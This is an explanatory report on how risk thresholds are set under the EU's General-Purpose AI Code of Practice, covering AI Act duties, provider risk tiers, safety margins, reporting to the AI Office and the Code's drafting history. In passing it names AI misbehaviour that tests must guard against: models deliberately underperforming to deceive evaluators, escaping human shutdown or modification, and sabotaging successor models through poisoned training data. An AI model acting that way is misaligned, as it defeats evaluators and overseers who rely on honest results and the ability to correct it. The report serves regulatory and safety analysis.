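# Who sets the risk thresholds under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

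## The AI Act's duties for the most advanced models and the place of the Code

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop large AI models and offer them in the European Union. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. For the most advanced models, the Act requires companies to assess and mitigate "systemic risks", such as help with building a biological weapon or the loss of human control over an AI system. The European Parliament and the Council, which passed the Act, did not specify how much systemic risk is acceptable. Under the Code, each company defines its own limits, justifies them to the European Commission (the EU's executive) and acts on them.

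### Which models the duties cover

The Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products that companies make with them. The definition accompanying artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can form part of many different downstream systems. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini meet this definition. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a model's provider as the company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market.

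Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission also uses a rough measure of the computation used in training. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* sets the threshold for a general-purpose model at 10^23 floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps computers perform during training. Every provider of a model above that threshold must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply only to models "with systemic risk".

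The AI Act defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which excludes harms that any ordinary software could cause. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, meaning through the companies and users who build on the model. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so which models have them changes as the technology advances. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in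 time", together with any others that have an equivalent impact.

The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter the class. A model qualifies if technical tools and benchmarks show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific advisory panel, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities in any model whose training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the threshold for a general-purpose model. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines allow a provider whose model exceeds 10^25 operations to argue from the model's actual capabilities that it presents no systemic risk.

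Training computation is a convenient measure because a company can count it without testing what the model can do, but it is crude and ages quickly. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, described the threshold as a relic of 2023 that tens of models would probably cross within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but as of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to doing so. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission describes the threshold as under review, but it is still 10^25 in the July 2026 text.

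This compute line is separate from the risk tiers at the centre of the Code. Legislators set the line in the Act, measured in arithmetic operations, and a provider whose model crosses it acquires duties. Article 51 does not forbid the provider to release that model, or one ten times larger. Each provider covered by these duties defines its own risk tiers, at least partly by what a model can do, and uses them to judge whether to go ahead. A provider might place a tier at the point where a model gives a novice substantial help towards making a known pathogen, and resolve not to release any such model without particular safeguards. Two models trained with the same amount of computation could fall in different tiers, and moving the compute line would not change any provider's tiers.

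### Four duties and no acceptable level

Article 55(1) adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk:

- They must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model, and the provider has to document it.
- They must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, whether they stem from the development of the model, its placing on the market or its use.
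- They must keep track of serious incidents and possible corrective measures, document them, and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.
- They must ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and for its physical infrastructure.

The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and the Act treats any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission.

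None of these duties sets a level of risk at which a provider must stop. The duty to evaluate covers how a provider tests its model, so a provider whose tests were done well would fully meet that duty even if they showed the model to be very dangerous. The duty to report incidents applies only after something has gone wrong. The cybersecurity duty requires "adequate" protection, but only of the model against intruders, and a perfectly secured model may still do harm when customers use it.

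The remaining duty is to assess and mitigate risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a provider mitigates a risk by reducing either one. Suppose a provider estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that its model contributes to a mass-casualty attack, and safeguards bring the estimate down to 1 in 2,000. The provider has mitigated the risk, but Article 55 offers no test for whether the remaining risk is low enough to justify release. It seems right to read the duty as having some end point, since otherwise a token effort would satisfy it, but somebody still has to decide where that end point lies.

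*Article 56*, the neighbouring provision on codes of practice, comes closest to setting a standard. It has the AI Office aim for codes whose risk measures are "proportionate to the risks" and take account of severity and probability. Proportionality means that larger risks call for more effort, but it does not limit the risk that remains afterwards. There is a reasonable case for leaving a numerical ceiling out of the statute, because legislators did fix a compute threshold and it was in dispute within three years.

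### What a code of practice is, and who has signed this one

Article 55(2) gives providers several ways to show that they meet the four duties. They may rely on a code of practice until there is a harmonised standard, meaning a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that complies with such a standard is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers. A provider that uses neither must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. A code carries less weight than a standard. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act, describe codes as having "limited legal effect" and giving no presumption of conformity.

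Article 56 sets out how a code is drawn up. The AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting, and may invite providers and national authorities to take part. Civil society organisations, industry, academics and independent experts may support the work. The Commission then publishes an assessment of whether the code covers the legal obligations, taking "utmost account" of the opinion of the AI Board, on which the member states sit. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate, the Commission could lay down common rules instead.

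The Code has three chapters, which the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes as separately authored. The Transparency chapter includes a standard form for documenting a model. The Copyright chapter covers the policy providers need to comply with EU copyright law. Both chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which contains the risk tiers, concerns only the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

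Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral AI. The other 14 are Aleph Alpha, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, AI Studio Delta, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, LINAGORA, Pleias and Open Hippo. The Commission's list in April 2026 included Accexible, which is no longer listed. Many of the 21 are small firms, and a signature from a company with no model in the systemic-risk class has little practical effect on risk tiers. Signatories also meet in a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, that is meant to keep their application of the Code consistent.

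Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign any of the Code, arguing that it goes beyond the Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot are also not on the list of signatories. Any provider with a covered model on the EU market owes all four duties whether or not it signs, but one that refuses has to show compliance another way. Meta has signed a different code, on the marking of AI-generated content, whose signatories the European Commission lists separately. The two codes are easy to confuse in news reports.

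### When the duties apply

The duties took effect a year before the Commission could enforce them, and providers of older models have longer to comply. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gave these dates when the Code was published.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for codes of practice, which the drafters miss by about ten weeks |
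| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Code |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties for general-purpose models begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin, for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | Enforcement extends to models that were on the market before August 2025 |

In the summer of 2026, the Digital Omnibus postponed other parts of the Act, namely the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software for sensitive uses or safety components in regulated products. Those rules now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Press coverage of "the AI Act delay" refers to this postponement.

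### Co-regulation, self-regulation and direct regulation

Lawyers call this kind of arrangement co-regulation, and the OECD, which tracks AI policy worldwide, classes the Code as a "co-regulatory instrument". The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003) defines the term. In co-regulation, a legislative act sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties in the field, such as companies, trade unions, employers or non-governmental organisations, with achieving them. Those parties may conclude voluntary agreements on the practical arrangements, the Commission checks that the agreements comply with the law, and the legislative act sets out what happens if someone fails to comply. In self-regulation, companies or associations adopt common guidelines for themselves, and the EU institutions generally take no position on the content.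 In direct regulation, the ordinary case, public authorities write both the aim and the detailed rule. If the AI Act had set a maximum tolerable probability of a mass-casualty event, it would have regulated the threshold directly.

The same agreement ruled out co-regulation and self-regulation "where fundamental rights or important political options are at stake". How much catastrophic risk a society will accept looks very much like an important political option, and the Act's own definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights. Under the 2003 criteria, then, the choice of a code for this purpose would have needed a defence. Those criteria are no longer in force. The Commission endorsed a successor agreement in December 2015, as EUbusiness' *EU agreement on better law-making* (2015) reported, and it replaced the old one the following year. The digital-rights network EDRi had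 objected that the draft successor omitted the compliance check on self-regulation and co-regulation. The choice of a code can also be defended on the merits, because Parliament and the Council made it themselves when they wrote codes of practice into the Act.

The Code also differs from the 2003 model in how it was made. Under the 2003 agreement, the Commission forwarded draft agreements to Parliament and the Council, and a law could give each of them two months to object. Article 56 contains no such step. Under the 2003 agreement, the affected parties were also expected to write the agreement themselves, whereas 13 independent experts wrote the Code, with providers among more than 1,000 contributors. Once a company has signed the Safety and Security chapter, it writes its own risk tiers, much as it would under self-regulation, but the tiers are backed by a statutory duty and the AI Office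 receives the company's reasoning.

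## How a provider sets and applies risk tiers under the Code

The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, written by the nine independent experts who chaired its working groups (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), contains ten commitments. The first four lead up to the decision whether a model's risks are acceptable. A provider that signs the Code first writes a Framework (Commitment 1). For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks (Commitment 2), analyses them and estimates their size (Commitment 3), and applies its own acceptance criteria to the results (Measure 4.1). The provider may proceed if the risks meet those criteria; otherwise it adds safeguards and starts again from identifying the risks (Measure 4.2). It must complete this process at least once before placing the model on the EU market, but it need not repeat earlier work that is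 still valid.

### The Framework

The Framework covers all of a provider's models. Under Measure 1.1, the provider must describe and justify its acceptance criteria, including its risk tiers, and outline the safeguards it would need once a model reached each tier. The provider also sets out when it will run lighter tests during development, how it will revise the document, and who inside the company is responsible for which work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for allocating these responsibilities. The provider must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to go ahead with a model, and by what process, though it may answer that they have no influence.

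METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, illustrates what a tier might look like in its template for an imaginary company, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). A model reaches the template's cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have security good enough to stop most malicious attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Before selling access, it must check the identity of customers who want advanced cyber functions, monitor for criminal use, and filter the model's inputs and outputs. METR notes that the Code prescribes neither the tier nor the safeguards, and warns that the safeguards might not be enough.

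In its Framework, the provider must also estimate, for every risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its existing models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it may draw on forecasts made jointly with other providers, but it has to state its assumptions and uncertainties. METR's template has blanks for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The forecasts matter because some safeguards take a long time to build. For example, a company that needs a year to secure its data centres but expects to cross a tier in four months can identify the delay before the model exists.

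A provider must confirm its Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before release. A Framework is confirmed when it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, regards this advance commitment as critical. It says that providers choose the level of risk they will accept, but cannot adjust it to suit a particular release because they fix it beforehand.

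A provider can relax a risk tier after setting it, because Measure 1.3 requires providers to update the Framework "as appropriate" and the Code does not forbid an update that moves a tier upwards. The provider must record how and why it made the change in a changelog, with a version number and a date. It must also reassess the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the Framework no longer works. This review covers any times the provider failed to follow its own rules. The wording does not make clear whether the two-week deadline applies to a revised tier as well as to the original Framework.

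### Identifying and estimating the risks

Every provider has to assess the four systemic risks that the Code specifies. The first is that a model helps people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or contributes to accidents with such materials. The second is loss of control, which means that humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The third is cyber offence, which covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those that a model makes possible for less skilled attackers. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which is the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do.

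The provider also looks for other risks that might be systemic. It must draw on a broad set of examples, including major accidents, privacy, economic security, concentration of power and animal welfare. It keeps only the risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. For each risk on the final list, it writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur. In one of METR's cyber scenarios, an AI system discovers several elite-level software flaws, which end up in a worm that spreads through critical systems faster than defenders can respond.

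Under Commitment 3, the provider starts its analysis with information that does not depend on the model, such as incident records, published research and expert interviews. It then tests the model and has to use "elicitation", technical work to draw out the most a model can do, because a model tested with poor instructions and no tools will look weaker than it is. At a minimum, the testers must match the skill of the attackers in the relevant scenario and the tools that customers are likely to connect to the model. They must also reduce the chance that the model deceives them, for example by deliberately underperforming. Samwald and colleagues suggest that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

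Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than an established reference model or the provider searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. In the second case, the provider must treat the missing evaluation as an additional source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The provider next combines its scenarios and test results in a risk model, which traces how the AI model's abilities could lead to harm. The provider then estimates how probable and how severe that harm would be. It may express the estimate in numbers, such as a percentage chance of a given amount of damage in euros, or in words such as "moderate" or "critical". This is a large concession to providers, because two companies can both rate a cyber risk "moderate" but mean very different probabilities, and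 neither has to give a figure.

### What Measure 4.1 fixes

For each identified risk, the provider must define tiers in terms of the model's capabilities. It may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies or the risk estimate itself. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, so that the provider always has a higher tier to prepare for. Under METR's template, for example, a company whose models already meet the biological tier has to write a second, higher one. If tiers do not suit a risk, the provider may use another criterion, unless the risk is one of the four specified risks. METR left the manipulation tier blank in its template, with a note that companies should define a measurable one.

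The provider must then describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and justify how using them this way "ensures" that the risk is acceptable. When it applies the tiers to a model, it must include a safety margin and take account of everything it learned while identifying and analysing the risks.

The provider has to do the same for the model's overall risk. Risks that are tolerable individually may not be tolerable together. For example, if four independent dangers each have a 1% chance of occurring in a year, the chance that at least one occurs is about 3.9%. Samwald and colleagues require a judgement on the total risk but do not prescribe a method. METR points to several possible methods, including an earlier proposal for a 10% yearly ceiling on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

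### What Measure 4.1 leaves open

The measure does not specify how many tiers there should be, and one is enough if the model has not reached it. It also does not specify which test to use or what score should count. It gives no figure for tolerable risk, such as a maximum number of expected deaths or a maximum yearly probability of a catastrophe.

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) came out a month before the Commission published the Code and reports on a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society convened by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It argues that the number of tiers and the cut-offs between them should depend on how much risk society will tolerate, and suggests surveying affected populations as one way to find out. It describes the choice of who sets the levels as an important political question that governments were leaving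 to the companies. Under the final Code, the companies still set the levels. Measure 3.1 mentions surveys and community consultations as optional ways to gather information about a risk, but a provider does not have to ask anybody how much risk they would accept.

Caputo and colleagues also wanted tiers to rest on expected harm wherever it could be modelled, as in the nuclear and aviation industries. Capability is easier to measure, but how dangerous it is depends on who has access to the model and how well potential victims defend themselves. The Code requires providers to define tiers by capability and lets them add harm estimates. Under Commitment 3, providers must still estimate the probability and severity of harm, and they must consider those estimates when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but Measure 4.1 does not specify how much weight to give them.

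### The safety margin

A safety margin allows for the ways in which a provider's assessment might be wrong or go out of date. It must be appropriate for the risk and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas. The danger may grow, for instance because the model becomes more capable after the assessment. The assessment may have missed something, so the provider can look at how accurate similar assessments were in the past. The safeguards may prove weaker than they seemed if users learn to get round them.

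Test scores tend to be too low, which is a good reason for the margin to count against the provider. Caputo and colleagues describe capability tests as giving only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a model may fail a test only because the testers did not find the right approach. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, criticise the AI Act for tacitly assuming that an AI system's risks stay fairly stable after release. Their criticism concerns agents, which are systems that pursue complex goals with limited human supervision and whose behaviour can change over long sequences of actions. The margin is one of the ways the Code deals with this kind of change, since a provider has to allow for future improvements.

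The Code sets no formula for the size of the margin. A provider that made no allowance would plainly break the rule unless it could show that there was nothing to allow for. But the provider chooses whether to allow 2 points or 20 points on a test, and it has to give the details in its Model Report.

### "Appropriate", "best practice" and "state of the art"

The tiers, the margin, the scenarios and the safeguards must all be "appropriate", which Samwald and colleagues define as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider can meet this standard through best practice, the state of the art, or methods more innovative than either.

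The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of models with systemic risk accept as best for assessing and mitigating those risks at a given time. "State of the art" goes beyond best practice and means the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology. According to the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The Code explicitly requires at least state-of-the-art methods for model evaluations, elicitation, risk modelling and risk estimation. These standards rise as the field advances, even if the Code is not amended.

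The group of providers whose views define best practice is small. The chairs and vice-chairs assumed when drafting that only about 5 to 15 providers would have the systemic-risk duties, according to their statement accompanying the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web copy of the text. A handful of competitors could therefore shift best practice by changing which methods they accept. The definition gives some protection against this because providers must accept a method as the *best* one, so a common shortcut that nobody would defend does not qualify.

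These definitions work well for methods, because a specialist can show that one elicitation technique brings out more of a model's capabilities than another. They help much less in deciding how much risk to accept, because research can estimate the chance of a disaster but cannot determine what chance is acceptable. However, the Framework as a whole must be state of the art, and the tiers are part of it. One could therefore argue that a tier far more permissive than anything leading researchers had proposed would fall short. This reading seems fair, but it requires an agreed body of proposals to measure against, and Caputo and colleagues found companies and policymakers taking divergent and sometimes incompatible approaches. The AI Office could narrow this gap, since the European Commission notes that the Office may issue guidance on concepts relevant to the Code.

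A provider must record its key decisions, including why it relies on any particular best practice or state-of-the-art method, and give the record to the AI Office on request. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers take positions on what "safe" means and when to stop testing without having to disclose them as decisions. This is only partly right for signatories, since they must keep these records, although the AI Office has to know what to ask for.

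### Proceeding or not proceeding

Under Measure 4.2, a provider may continue developing a model, place it on the market or use it only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The provider therefore cannot keep developing or using a dangerous model, even in-house. It must also act if it can reasonably foresee that the risks will soon become unacceptable.

When a provider acts, it holds the model back, restricts access to it, or withdraws it if it is already on sale, as necessary. It then adds safeguards and repeats the identification, analysis and acceptance decision. In most cases, a provider whose model reaches a tier will therefore have to put the matching safeguards from its Framework in place and judge the risk again with them working. Reaching a tier does not amount to a ban, though a provider could choose to designate a tier at which it would stop altogether.

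Measure 4.2 assigns this judgement to the provider alone. It contains no procedure for resolving a disagreement with the AI Office, so whether the Office can substitute its own view depends on the Commission's powers under the AI Act.

### Older models as safe reference models

A provider can avoid some of the work if its new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". To qualify as a reference, a model must either have gone through the full process, with its risks found acceptable and a Model Report delivered to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter was published on 10 July 2025. The provider must also have detailed knowledge of the reference model, which the Code assumes for the provider's own models, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

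The second model must not introduce a materially different risk scenario or have any known difference from the reference model that would materially increase the risk. It must also score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially increase the risk. If it meets these conditions for a given risk, the provider does not need independent external evaluators for that risk, before or after release. If it meets them for every identified risk, the provider is also exempt from updating the Model Report every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

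A model from early 2025 can serve as a benchmark for others because of its release date, even though no provider ever had to show under Measure 4.1 that it posed an acceptable risk. This matters less and less in practice. According to the chairs' statement, the most advanced models on the EU market at the time included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new flagship will score well above them and so cannot use them as a reference, but a small, cheap model released in 2026 might be able to.

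### What the AI Office receives, and when

The provider sets out its conclusions about a model in the Model Report, which under Measure 7.2 must contain a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The provider must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators or other external parties influenced the decision. Under Measure 7.3, it must include the evaluation results, how the testers obtained them, and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It also has to compare the risk when safeguards are in place with what the model can do when testers fully draw out its abilities.

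| Document | When the AI Office must have access |
|---|---|
| Framework, or an update of it | Within five business days of the company confirming it |
| Model Report | By the time of release, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
| Interim Model Report, if the full one is late | Without delay |
| Updated Model Report | Within five business days of the company confirming it |

A company must confirm its first Framework two weeks before the model goes on sale and give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, so the AI Office should have it about a week before the sale date. The Framework must be unredacted. The Model Report may have redactions only where national security law requires them.

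Providers may use the 15 extra business days only if the AI Office considers that they are acting in good faith. The interim report must include the reasons for proceeding and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can omit the test results. The AI Office could therefore have the provider's argument but lack most of the evidence for roughly the first three weeks after a model's release.

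After release, the provider has to update the report when it has reason to believe that a serious incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or anything else has materially undermined the report's justification. For each of its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or a better one will replace it within a month. If the provider itself materially changes a model, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version.

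None of these steps involves approval. The provider can release the model the same day the AI Office receives the Model Report, without waiting for a reply. The deadlines were somewhat flexible in the Code's first year. The European Commission said in its Q&A on the Code that the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026.

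### Two providers with the same model

An invented example shows how much depends on the provider's choices. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, have models that are identical in every relevant respect and plan to sell them to the same kinds of customer. Both companies use the same test of 200 hacking tasks, and each model solves 76, or 38%. Alder has set its cyber tier at 50%, and Birch has set its cyber tier at 70%.

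Alder adds two margins to the 38% score. It adds 10 points for under-elicitation, because outside users with better tools raised past models' scores by about that much within weeks, and 5 points for improvements it expects to make after release. The total is 53%, so Alder treats the tier as reached. If Alder had allowed only 6 points for under-elicitation, the total would have been 49% and the tier would not have been reached. The score is also subject to random error. With 200 independent tasks, a score of 38% is compatible with a true success rate of about 31% to 45%.

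Alder can still release the model, but it must first put in place the safeguards that its Framework requires at that tier, perhaps identity checks and monitoring. It must then reassess the risk, allowing for users who get round those safeguards. If 50% was its highest tier, it must also define a higher one, say at 80%, and forecast when its models will reach it. To comply with the Code, Alder still has to justify its view that the remaining risk is acceptable, however cautious it was at the first step.

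Birch uses the same 15-point margin and also arrives at 53%, well short of 70%, so Birch releases the model without the additional safeguards. Its tier meets the formal criteria because it is based on a capability, it is measurable, the model has not reached it, and Birch has applied a margin. The margin would have had to be 32 points to change the outcome.

The Code permits Birch's choice only if 70% is an appropriate tier and Birch can justify how using it ensures that the risk is acceptable. The two percentages alone are not enough to tell whether Birch meets that requirement. Alder's lower tier does not show that Birch has broken the Code, since one company's practice is not what providers in general accept as best. Birch's model could still be unsafe even though Birch complies on the formal points.

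Other facts would count against Birch. If its own risk modelling had found that a model with a 50% success rate would let small criminal gangs shut down hospitals, a tier of 70% would contradict its analysis. If it had tested the model without the tools its customers use, the 38% would be unreliable. If it planned an upgrade for the following month that would add 25 points instead of 5, its total would be 73%. Birch would then have to act before releasing the model, because it could foresee crossing the tier soon.

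Real cases are harder to compare because providers seldom use the same tests in the same way. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* describes this problem for biological risk, where providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If Birch's 200 tasks were much easier than Alder's, its 70% threshold could be the stricter of the two.

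Suppose instead that Birch had set its tier at 50%, seen the total of 53%, and then raised the tier to 70%. Measure 1.3 would not clearly prohibit this. Birch would have to explain the change in the changelog, send the revised Framework to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it, and defend the new tier as appropriate. Birch might have a good reason, such as new evidence that the test overstates what attackers can do in practice, but the timing would give the AI Office grounds to ask what the reason was.

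## How the Code was drafted between September 2024 and July 2025

The December 2024 draft of the Code would have made it harder for Alder and Birch to set such different tiers. The experts writing it proposed that companies define their tiers on a shared scale where possible and follow any AI Office guidance on what level of risk is unacceptable. Neither proposal is in the final Measure 4.1. The successive drafts show when the experts changed their approach and, in many cases, which objections they were answering.

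### Who wrote the Code and who could comment

The AI Office ran the process but appointed 13 outside experts, five chairs and eight vice-chairs, to write the text. According to the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024), the Office selected them for expertise, experience and independence, including having no financial interests, and for a balance of gender and geography. Nuria Oliver and Alexander Peukert led the working group on transparency and copyright. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio led the one on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance inside companies. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and their six vice-chairs wrote the rules on systemic risk, including the tiers.

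The Office gave the chairs legal advice and organisational support, but it also took positions on the Code's content. In a box above the list of systemic risks in the second draft, it argued that systemic risk has to mean the same thing for all providers, including those that do not sign the Code, so the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead. The list stayed in the Code.

Everyone else took part by commenting. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a progress page from March 2025, describes an open call in July 2024 and an online kick-off on 30 September with nearly 1,000 participants. They included model providers, companies that build on the models, industry associations, civil society organisations, copyright holders and academics. Participants could speak at working-group meetings or send written comments within two weeks. Public bodies from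 around the world attended as observers.

In every drafting round, the Commission also invited providers to separate workshops with the chairs and vice-chairs. The first took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. Member states followed the work through the AI Board, and a subgroup of the Board met the chairs. The European Parliament invited the chairs and the AI Office to a meeting in December 2024.

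### A short timetable

The chairs published three drafts for comment before the final text. The response figures come from *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025).

| Date | Stage | Written responses |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Opening consultation closes | 427 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
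| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | None invited |

The first two drafts each drew roughly one response for every three participants. These totals are a poor measure of the balance of opinion, because a trade association with hundreds of members counts the same as a single academic.

The second draft came only five weeks after the first, and participants needed part of that time to comment. In the second draft, the chairs warned that an unchanged passage was not necessarily settled, since they might not have got to it yet. Participants had 27 days, over Christmas and New Year, to respond to that draft and 19 days to respond to the third.

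The third draft was late. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, reports that the draft was due in the week of 17 February and that the chairs wanted more time to incorporate feedback and make the text legally robust. The analysis adds that some industry executives had criticised the draft rules. In its March notice of the third draft, the Commission still expected a final text in May. The Code missed its legal deadline and left providers 23 days to study it before their duties began.

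### From a shared scale to separate tiers

In both the second and third drafts, providers were to define the tiers themselves. The drafts differ in how far they limited that freedom.

| | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparability of tiers | Fixed scale across companies, where possible | No shared scale | No shared scale |
| Tier that every provider must define | One at which risk is unacceptable | One at which risk is unacceptable | One that the model has not reached |
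| Performance indicators | Dozens, many with percentage targets | None | None |
| Risks that every provider must assess | Five, including illegal discrimination | Four | Four |

Measure 4.2 of the second draft required a provider to define, for each risk, at least one tier at which the risk would be unacceptable, "potentially in the absence of" safeguards, and to justify its choice. The tiers had to follow best practice, international approaches and any guidance from the AI Office, "including but not limited to the choice of unacceptable level of risk". This wording would have let the Office set a common limit for signatories without reopening the Code. Its practical effect is hard to judge, since the Office would first have had to issue the guidance and defend a level.

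The chairs removed the shared scale in the third draft, explaining that it contradicted companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. The two do conflict. If one company defines its cyber tier as a skill, such as breaking into a hardened network, and another as expected damage in euros, the tiers have no common unit. The chairs could instead have required every company to use the same kind of tier, but they chose to keep the flexibility.

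The chairs also removed the explicit reference to guidance on the unacceptable level. A provider's criteria still had to align with best practices endorsed by recognised international bodies or groups of experts, or with AI Office guidance where it existed. Tiers became compulsory only for risks on the mandatory list, which the chairs attributed to feedback that tiers may not suit every risk. They did not name who gave that feedback.

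The third draft gives two examples of how high an unacceptable tier might be. In the first, a model can fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state organisation, at no greater cost than human experts. A provider would need a very high standard of security before reaching this tier, and the chairs noted that such security did not yet exist. In the second, a model sabotages the development of its successors by poisoning their training data and planting hidden weaknesses in the code that runs them. The chairs stressed that the examples were meant to show the structure of a tier and that they did not endorse the content.

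The final text no longer requires a tier labelled unacceptable. It requires only a tier that the model has not yet reached, and a provider may plan to go beyond that tier with better safeguards. The final text is stricter in one respect, because every tier must now refer to what the model can do, whereas the third draft let providers define tiers purely by harmful outcomes or scenarios. This makes companies' tiers somewhat easier to compare but no more similar.

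The chairs attached notes to the second and third drafts explaining what they had changed and why. The final text has no such notes, so it is harder to find out who wanted these last changes.

### Performance indicators

When the first draft came out, the Commission announced that the final version would include key performance indicators where relevant, according to *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*. The second draft contained dozens of provisional indicators. For example, providers would have had to define an unacceptable tier for 100% of identified risks. At least 80% of the evaluations for the highest tier would have had to be state of the art, and half of the evaluations used as evidence for that tier would have had to have been reproduced.

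The chairs deleted all of the indicators in the third draft and told readers not to expect them back. The reason they usually gave was that the indicators were "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that a company could meet an indicator's target without serving its purpose. For instance, a provider with eight excellent tests and four rougher ones could raise its score from 67% to 100% by leaving the rougher tests out of its report, although the AI Office would know less as a result. Some respondents had also read the indicators on company governance as compulsory, which the chairs had not intended.

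The loss makes only a limited difference to the thresholds. The indicator on unacceptable tiers only measured whether a tier existed, so a tier that no model could reach would have scored as well as a cautious one. Another deleted indicator measured whether a provider's Framework was comparable in rigour, breadth and depth to those of other providers with similar risks. It set no limit, but it would have given the AI Office a reason to compare Alder's and Birch's Frameworks.

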